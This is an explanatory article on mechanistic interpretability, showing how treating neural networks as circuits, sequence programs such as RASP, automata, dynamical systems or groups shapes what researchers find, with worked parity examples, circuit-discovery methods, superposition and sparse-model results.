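# How the choice of a formal model of computation shapes what interpretability researchers find in neural networks

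## What does it mean to explain a neural network with a model of computation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns, but what it learns is stored in a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. To explain such a network, researchers map it onto something they already understand: a circuit of logic gates, a short program, a machine that moves between a few states, a system whose state changes over time, or an algebraic structure such as a group. Each of these is a model of computation, a formal account of a computation's states, its basic steps and the rules for combining them.

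Researchers were explaining neural networks with models of computation before the field was called interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) connects today's work on circuits in language models to studies from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. Both the networks and the models of computation used to explain them have changed since then, so it is hard to tell how much of what researchers report comes from the networks and how much from the model of computation.

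### Networks as arithmetic

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. Most steps either multiply the incoming numbers by fixed weights and add the results, or apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The intermediate numbers for a particular input are called activations. In principle, one could write the whole network as a single formula. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) accepts this but argues that the formula would be useless as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context. An explanation has to identify which numbers matter and for what, and the formula gives them all equal standing.

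The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A standard layer makes two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

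Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for every position it can draw on (in most language models, only the current one and those before it). The weights sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for each possible next token. If we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Barez and colleagues regard this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

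A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a state from each symbol to the next:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the current symbol, h_{t−1} is the old state and F is the same function at every step. In many recent designs, F only multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the symbol and then adds a term. Older designs also pass the result through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. A recurrent network takes one step per symbol, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is.

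### What the choice fixes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, leave the term "computational model" open-ended, with automata, Turing machines and Python programs as clear cases. They require only that one can read the model causally, as a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. A frame is a model of computation used as the language for explaining a network.

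Choosing a model of computation determines what the variables are, what the basic steps are, how those steps combine, and when two descriptions count as the same. The variables are bits on wires for a circuit, one current state for an automaton, and a point in continuous space for a dynamical system. A basic step might be a logic gate, a line of a program or a multiplication. In a circuit, the steps combine by feeding forward without loops, whereas an automaton applies one transition table again and again.

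How many algorithms one finds in a set of networks depends on how fine a description one wants. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count and look for duplicates. From each they generated 100 variants, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They then scored the similarity of the networks' internal activations from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting, and it also separated the individual procedures. The networks can therefore be grouped into two algorithms or six, and Sun and Toneva argue that definitions of sameness fail unless one first chooses a level of abstraction.

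### The parity of 1011, five ways

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. The string 1011 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. All five frames can express the task of computing parity, each in a different way.

As a Boolean circuit, the computation uses XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One gate takes the first two bits, 1 and 0, and outputs 1. Another takes the last two, 1 and 1, and outputs 0. A third gate combines these results and outputs 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. The circuit has three gates in two layers, so it is natural to ask how many gates and layers longer strings need. A tree of XOR gates needs one fewer gate than there are bits, and one more layer each time the string doubles in length.

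Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, so a string of n bits has n sensitive positions. For any function that a one-layer transformer can compute, the average number of sensitive positions grows at most about as fast as the square root of n. They also built a four-layer transformer that computes parity without unrealistic assumptions used in earlier constructions, such as position codes that depend on the length of the whole string. The transformer's depth can stay constant while the tree of gates keeps growing, because attention draws on every position at once and counts as a single step.

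RASP is a family of small programming languages whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Attention can only average, so to decide whether 1011 has an odd or even number of 1s, a RASP-style program averages the bits to get 3/4, multiplies by the length to get a count of 3, and looks up whether 3 is odd or even. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a real transformer by hand to use a similar method. They include an extra start token in the length, so their average for this string is 3/5. An MLP then marks the position whose number equals the count, position 3, and a second round of attention compares the odd positions with the even ones. In tests, the network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but without layer normalisation its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings grew.

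A natural test of a program is whether it works on inputs of every length. *ALTA* (2024), which introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, compared two programs for parity. One flips a bit each time it meets a 1, and the other sums the 1s and then takes the remainder after division by 2. Transformers trained on ordinary examples behaved like the summing program. They worked on somewhat longer strings but failed once a string held more 1s than any in training. A possible reason, according to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), is that for a function as sensitive as parity, even the slightest deviation from an exact solution leads to failure once inputs are long enough. A correct transformer can therefore exist but be very hard to reach by training.

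The remaining three descriptions all follow the string from left to right.

| Symbols read so far | Automaton: current state | Dynamical system: current value | Algebra: product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | even | near +1 | +1 |
| 1 | odd | near −1 | −1 |
| 10 | odd | near −1 | −1 |
| 101 | even | near +1 | +1 |
| 1011 | odd | near −1 | −1 |

The automaton has two states. It switches state on each 1 and stays in the same state on each 0. It draws attention to memory, since one bit is enough for a string of any length. Saying that a network works this way is a substantive claim, because there are other ways to get the answer. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, describe two solutions for the same kind of recurrent layer. In one, the layer keeps a running total of the 1s and a later stage takes the remainder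 after dividing by 2. The total can reach t after t symbols, so storing it takes about log₂(t + 1) bits, which eventually exceeds any fixed precision. In the other, the state h becomes 1 − h on each 1, so it is always either 0 or 1, however long the string is.

A dynamical description places the same two conditions in a continuous space, where a state can be slightly wrong. If the value is 0.9 when it should be 1, multiplying by −1 gives −0.9, and the error of 0.1 remains through every later step. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved that a recurrent network whose update only multiplies the state and adds to it cannot correct such errors if it preserves the correct states exactly. A nonlinear update can move the value back toward the correct one. After training on strings of up to 60 symbols, their tanh networks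 stayed at least 90% accurate on parity at 1,000 symbols, the longest length they tried. Several of the purely linear designs did as well on parity, so the effects of uncorrected errors can take many steps to appear.

In algebraic terms, each 1 contributes a factor of −1 and each 0 a factor of +1. For 1011 the product is (−1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which means odd. The numbers +1 and −1 form a group under multiplication: multiplying any two gives another member, multiplying by +1 changes nothing, and multiplying by the same element twice returns the original number. This description directs attention to the task's symmetry. Multiplication here ignores order, so 1011, 1101 and 0111 all have the same parity. It also ignores grouping, so a circuit that combines bits in pairs and an automaton that reads them from left to right get the same answer. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent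 Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this description needs only the signs of a network's multipliers. Any positive multiplier for 0 and any negative one for 1 will work, because the sign of the product gives the parity whatever its size.

The five descriptions give the same answer for every string of four bits, and more than one can be true of the same network. The last three could all describe a recurrent network that works as a two-state machine, with states near +1 and −1 and updates that multiply the state by a sign. A network that counts the 1s and then checks the total follows a different procedure and has different internal values.

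### Interventions and faithfulness

Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone which procedure a network follows, so they intervene by changing an internal activation and observing how the output changes. The simplest intervention, ablation, removes a component. A more informative one, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts. A model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin. Researchers save the activations from the France run, then rerun the Germany prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers Paris, that component carried information the model uses to choose its answer.

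A researcher can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a network's activations, and the probe may succeed even when the network doesn't use that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

Researchers can use patching to test whether a network computes parity the way the circuit does. The gate for the last two bits outputs 0 on 1011 and 1 on 0010. If certain activations correspond to this gate, then copying them from the run on 0010 into the run on 1011 should give the last gate 1 and 1, and the network's answer should switch to even. Both original strings have odd parity, so carrying over the other run's answer could not produce this result. In a recurrent network that keeps only the parity of everything read so far, no single state holds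 the parity of the last two bits alone. The circuit would match that network's output on every string but would still misdescribe how the network computes it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how a network computes its outputs, beyond matching the outputs themselves. Judging it also depends on the choice of variables. Geiger and colleagues consider a circuit of the same shape as the one above, but with gates that output 1 when their inputs are equal, so the final output is 1 when the input has an even number of 1s. They compare it with a second circuit that stores a result for the first pair and a result for all four bits, much as the left-to-right network does. Each circuit can be translated into the other without losing information, but an intervention that sets the first pair's gate in the original requires two simultaneous changes in the second. Whether the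 second circuit implements the first therefore depends on which translations are allowed, which is the central issue in the formal theory of causal abstraction.

Faithfulness cannot be the only standard for an explanation, since a giant formula for the whole network is perfectly faithful but too complex to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) splits the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity. The choice of a model of computation affects both, because it determines which interventions look natural, and a pattern that takes one line to describe in one model of computation may take pages in another.

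### How a frame could matter

The choice of a formal model of computation could influence which tasks researchers study. Parity is a convenient test partly because it is a standard first example of both an automaton, with two states, and a group, with two elements. Chung and colleagues ran their main experiments on parity and two other tasks, all three drawn from groups. Such results can be correct without explaining much about how a language model writes a summary, a task for which nobody has a transition table. The evidence for this effect is the record of which tasks researchers chose to study.

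The choice of a model of computation could also determine which of several correct descriptions researchers give a network. For example, one researcher might describe a recurrent network as flipping a sign, while another describes it as a two-element group, and both would be right. Each description can still miss part of the network's behavior, as the group description does when it leaves out a slow drift. Applying two models of computation to the same network would show this effect.

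The most serious possibility is that a frame produces a false finding. A researcher might study a network that keeps a running total of the 1s in a string, test it only on short strings, and sort its activations into "odd" and "even". The network would then look like a two-state machine, which should work at any length, but it will fail once the total exceeds what it can handle. The transformers in *ALTA* broke down when strings contained more 1s than in training. Calling them two-state machines would misdescribe what they compute, and longer strings or a well-chosen intervention could expose the error.

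## What becomes visible when a network is treated as a circuit?

The word "circuit" has two meanings in this field. In complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, it means a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of logic gates like the XOR circuit for parity. Theorists use such circuits to prove what an architecture can compute with any choice of weights. Interpretability researchers use the word for a subgraph of one trained network's computation that reproduces a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, neurons or features, and they usually carry continuous numbers rather than bits. In both senses a circuit is a wiring diagram with a fixed number of steps, and this explains much of what researchers see and miss when they treat a network as a circuit.

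### Threshold circuits and the limits of a single pass

A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling strings of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with two classes of such families, AC0 and TC0. In both, the depth stays constant as the input grows, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and a gate can take any number of inputs. AC0 circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. TC0 circuits can also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

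Majority gates allow a circuit to count in constant depth. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) cites the classic result that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but TC0 circuits can do so easily. Adding inputs fixed at 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a test for "at least k ones". On the string 1011, the tests for at least one, two, three and four ones give 1, 1, 1 and 0. Flipping the second and fourth results gives 1, 0, 1, 1. Three of these four values are 1, so a final majority gate outputs 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. If the string had an even number of 1s, exactly half of the values would be 1 and the gate would output 0. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers, whereas the tree of XOR gates gets deeper as the string grows.

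A transformer is in TC0 if it stores each number with a few more bits every time the input doubles in length, which is enough to hold a count of the tokens. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. The hardest part to replace is attention's averaging, which majority gates can do in constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, joining these circuits gives a circuit of constant depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the bound still holds if the network's width grows polynomially with the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved a tighter limit for transformers with constant precision, which fall within AC0 and so cannot compute parity at every input length.

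The TC0 bound suggests that transformers will struggle with problems that seem to need many dependent steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. Theorists commonly conjecture that TC0 circuits cannot do this. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for graphs of every size. The prediction depends on this conjecture because the proven limits on TC0 circuits are weak. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), the proofs show only that some problems need circuits of slightly more than linear size, which is too weak a limit to rule anything out for transformers. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

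The bound also assumes that the model answers without writing intermediate text. When a model writes such text and reads it back, each new token adds another pass, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the size of the problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens remains inside TC0. With polynomially many tokens, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

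None of this identifies what a particular network does with a particular prompt. For any fixed input length, every function can be computed by some Boolean circuit, so a researcher who wants to know how a trained model picks its next word has to look inside the model.

### Finding a circuit in a trained network

Barez and colleagues trace the use of "circuit" in interpretability to "Circuits", a 2020 research programme that described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms. The best-known early circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads produced that answer.

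The search for a circuit starts with a graph in which each component has an edge to every later one. These edges exist because the residual stream is a sum, so a component's input has one term for each earlier component. To test the edge from head A to head B, the researcher replaces A's term in B's input with the value A produces on a prompt with different names, and leaves A's term in every other input unchanged. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls, the edge matters. The researcher works back from the output, discarding edges that make little difference, and the remaining edges form the candidate circuit. Conmy and colleagues automated this pruning in 2023.

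Researchers then test the remaining circuit by disabling everything outside it, which shows whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and by disabling only the circuit, which shows whether it is necessary. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When they disabled the copying heads, other heads partly took over, so the damage from removing a component can understate what it normally does. Passing these tests also doesn't make a circuit the only explanation, since many different Boolean circuits can explain even a small network trained on XOR.

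The result also depends on what replaces a disabled component. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a model must remember whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name and differ only in the variable's first value. Copying activations from one prompt to its partner leaves the name unchanged, so this method misses the part of the network that carries the name forward. Replacing activations with their average over many texts removes the name as well, which reveals that part.

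### Many ANDs from few neurons

The nodes in such a graph often have no single meaning. A neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of the text, and a leading explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as representing more features than the network has dimensions. Superposition works because features are sparse. Only a few are present in any one input, so they can share dimensions and rarely interfere with each other. Researchers first studied how networks store features this way. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how a layer could also compute new features from old ones.

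For features that are either 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron can compute an AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. That costs one neuron per AND, but neurons can also share the work. Take 18 features, a₁ to a₉ and b₁ to b₉, and suppose a layer must compute the nine ANDs that pair each a with the b of the same number. Write the numbers in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
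| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Six neurons are enough, one for each row and one for each column. Each neuron adds up all the a and b features in its row or column, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. To check whether a₅ and b₅ are both present, the circuit averages the outputs of the neurons for the middle row and the middle column, and returns yes if the result exceeds 3/4.

| Features present | Middle row | Middle column | Average for "a₅ and b₅" |
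|---|---|---|---|
| a₅, b₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₅, b₄ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a₅, b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₅, a₄, a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

All nine answers are right as long as at most two features are present. The last line of the table shows how a third feature can cause a false alarm. A graph whose nodes are neurons would describe this layer badly, because no neuron stands for just one AND. Removing the middle-row neuron, for example, breaks the ANDs for 4, 5 and 6 together.

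Hänni and colleagues use the same idea with random groups in place of rows and columns. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, and the readout for a pair averages all the neurons connected to both members, so that accidental overlaps mostly cancel. They proved that if the number of features present at once has a fixed limit, the number of neurons needed to compute every pairwise AND of m features grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. If the inputs arrive in superposition, roughly √m neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors. These results apply when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion, which is well below the 500 billion neurons needed for one per pair but far more than the number of features.

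In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed. The limit applies to an architecture that can compute any chosen list of k pairwise ANDs, given suitable weights. Each list needs its own setting of the weights, and there are so many lists that telling them apart takes about k log k bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits, n must be at least about √(k log k). Ignoring constant factors, computing a million ANDs would need about 4,500 neurons, while storing a million sparse features could take as few as 20 dimensions. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. The smaller numbers of Hänni and colleagues do not contradict the limit, since a network built only to compute all pairs does not need different weights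 for different lists.

Proving that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over a toy network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it looked like it was computing in superposition. Later experiments showed that the advantage came from a linear mixing term in the training target and vanished without that term. Training on the clean target with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily did make features share neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy version of the all-pairs task and reports dense circuits, whereas the proofs generally rely on sparse weights. Finding an AND with a probe is also weak evidence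 that the network learned to compute it, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer of random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable.

### Sparse stand-ins and attribution graphs

If neurons make poor nodes, one remedy is to replace the layer with something whose units are easier to interpret. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate an MLP. From the MLP's input h it computes a long list of feature activations, and from these it rebuilds the MLP's output:

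f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The list f is much longer than h, but training pushes nearly all of f's entries to zero on any given input. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but rebuilds its own input. Both assume that a few directions from a large dictionary are enough to describe the activations.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs. The method runs one prompt through the model, replaces the MLPs with transcoders, corrects the transcoders' errors on that prompt, and fixes the attention weights at their values from the original run. Each feature's effect on a later feature's input is then linear. It equals the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant, and this product is the weight of the edge between them. Removing the small edges leaves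 a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted token, and researchers can test this graph by suppressing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues traced many behaviours of production models this way, including addition. Gao and colleagues point out that the connections between features are too noisy to interpret across all prompts at once, so each clean graph describes only one prompt.

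An attribution graph describes the model only if the stand-in computes what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested nine sets of transcoders and sparse autoencoders on five open-weight model families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They searched for the sentence changes that most disturbed the features, comparing the 20 most active features before and after each change. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap at the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, where 1 means identical lists. At 0.27, eight or nine of the 20 features remained in the list, and at 0.70 about 17 did. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

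In Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, all four biological features dropped out of the top eight for a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory. They produced this by searching the space spanned by the activations of paraphrases, so no actual rewording of the sentence had that effect. They also note that a model may react to a synonym, in which case an accurate stand-in for the model should change too. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. Stable features would also prove little, since a stand-in that always activated the same features would look perfectly stable without explaining anything.

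For that reason they also measured the stand-ins' error directly, using formal verification to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the model anywhere in a region around a sentence. On GPT-2 the error was substantial in every layer and grew towards the later ones. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with this bound in mind cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive. They attribute this to GPT-2's own fragility, which seems reasonable because the retrained autoencoder was much closer to the model. An auditor who relied on a list of active features would still have to allow for that fragility.

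### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided stand-ins by training transformers whose own weights are sparse. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that still did the task well when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models of comparable ability.

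One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At the opening mark, the first MLP produces two signals: one is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Few published explanations of a language model's behaviour are as complete. Treating a network as a circuit is useful because it lets researchers locate a behaviour in specific parts and predict that the behaviour will survive if they remove everything else and fail if they remove those parts. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions for this circuit.

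Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. To determine how many brackets should close a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. A long list should dilute the average, causing the model to fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The full model and dense models of similar ability did fail in this way.

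*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results on small models trained on simple stories, but found that pruning can produce a mechanism the full model doesn't use. One test set a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences that paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it cannot have been using that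 rule.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set disabled nodes to zero instead of their average, which produced smaller circuits that, by Drori's own account, may be less faithful. Selecting small circuits that score well evidently isn't enough to ensure faithfulness, and testing them on sentences unlike those used for pruning is a simple safeguard.

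Sparsity helps most when it is present during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that single weights in models trained this way often have a recognisable function, far more often than in dense models. Removing weights after training does not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning vision transformers reduced the number of weights in their circuits but not the share of the model's remaining weights that those circuits used.

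Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of leading models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

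### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A logic gate is either on or off, but many quantities in these networks are graded. Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. In the bracket task, a node had three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one, and inside a nested one. The values of some nodes that feed attention grew steadily with position in the text, apparently to favour recent tokens. Explaining such a node requires saying what the size of its value means as well as when it is active. A quantity spread over several dimensions, such as an angle, is even harder to explain, because the graph shows the nodes and edges but not the shape their values form together.

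An attribution graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to that token. Later work by Kamath and colleagues traces attention scores back to features, but the explanation is usually spread over many heads. Pruning can hide the problem by removing the attention pattern that needs explaining. In one of Drori's pronoun circuits, a head attended equally to every token, although it attends strongly to the name in the full model. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that respond to names.

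A wiring diagram also depends on the length of the input. The attribution graph for a ten-word prompt has nodes at about ten positions. A longer prompt produces a different graph, and neither graph contains the rule that generates both. Complexity theorists handle this by requiring one simple procedure to produce the circuits for all lengths. Gao and colleagues' circuits come closer to a general rule than attribution graphs do, because their method keeps or removes each node at all positions at once. Even so, they could not have predicted the failure on long lists from the nodes and edges alone. They also had to know that the attention head, which operates on the whole sequence, divides by the number of tokens.

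## What becomes visible when a network is treated as a program over sequences?

Because its variables are whole sequences, a program over sequences can cover inputs of any length, unlike a wiring diagram for a single prompt. For example, the line "at every position, fetch the previous token" applies to ten words or a thousand. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the original RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Researchers had long described recurrent networks as finite-state machines, and Weiss and colleagues wanted a comparable model of computation for transformers.

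### Select, aggregate and element-wise map

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds further sequences of the same length. An element-wise map applies the same function at each position, as an MLP does. Select tests every pair of positions for a condition such as "same token" or "one position earlier", and records the results in a square table of true and false entries, which is an idealised attention pattern. Aggregate takes such a table and a sequence of values, and at each position it averages the values at the selected positions. If position 3 selects positions 1 and 2, and the values are 10, 20 and 30, aggregate returns 15 at position 3. Programs have no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

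These operations are enough to find the most frequent character in the string "abcb". In the table, the entries of each triple stand for a, b and c.

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | a | b | c | b |
| Element-wise: mark the token | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Select: every position | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
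| Aggregate: average the marks | (¼, ½, ¼) | (¼, ½, ¼) | (¼, ½, ¼) | (¼, ½, ¼) |
| Element-wise: largest entry | b | b | b | b |

A string of a thousand characters needs the same steps. A transformer could carry them out with one attention head that weights all positions equally, followed by a step that picks the largest share.

A RASP program also predicts how large a transformer the task requires, since each aggregate takes an attention head in a layer after the ones that produce its inputs. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the predicted sizes. On seven of the tasks, the best transformer reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but its attention patterns clearly matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in a string that begins with a start marker. For sorting, the program needed two layers, but transformers with one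 layer did about as well. They seem to have counted each token and sorted from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small.

When Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers to reproduce the programs' attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned patterns close to the intended ones and stayed above 99% accuracy. A transformer can therefore run a program that training on the task alone would not have produced, and writing a program for a task doesn't reveal what a trained network does.

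### Turning programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler represents the program as a graph and lists the values that each variable can take. It then turns each element-wise map into an MLP and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head, and assigns them to layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Each variable gets a separate set of dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled models have no layer normalisation.

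Tracr gives researchers networks whose mechanisms they already know, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used it to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a network to recover the program from the weights. This network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress their compiled models into fewer dimensions, the resulting models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition.

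In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained modified transformers whose attention and internal variables are discrete, so that each trained model can be read as a program. Their work leaves open whether ordinary transformers learn anything similar.

### Short programs and long inputs

The best reason to expect that they do comes from length generalisation. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained a transformer to count from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly over sequences of 100. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

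- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only what transformers learn easily.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

Parity is a test of this conjecture. The RASP-style program for parity described earlier ends by looking up whether a count is odd or even. Full RASP allows that lookup as one element-wise map, however large the count. Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program for parity in RASP-L, and transformers trained on the ordinary version of the task did not generalise. They then changed how the input and intermediate steps were written so that a short program existed, and transformers trained from scratch on this version generalised well.

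Failing to write a program does not prove that none exists. C-RASP, a dialect Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, makes the question of whether one exists more precise because its programs can only count positions and compare weighted sums of the counts, for example to check whether a string has more a's than b's. A fixed program contains a fixed number of comparisons, but the parity of a string changes every time the number of 1s rises by one. The threshold circuit for parity used more gates for longer strings, whereas a C-RASP program has to handle every length with the same comparisons. This is the intuition for why no C-RASP program computes parity.

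Zhou and colleagues called their conjecture "phenomenological". They claimed that a short program predicts generalisation but left open whether the trained weights implement that program.

### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested this directly by training small GPT-2-style transformers in the ordinary way and translating them into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. D-RASP uses the same weighted averages as real attention, so a position can draw more heavily on some positions than on others.

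The translation relies on an assumption about layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its spread. The spread varies with the input. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace the division with a constant and barely change the model's outputs:

(x − mean) / spread · γ + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

Here γ and β are learned parameters of the original model, and γ′ is the new constant. If the two sides are exactly equal, D-RASP can provably express the whole transformer exactly.

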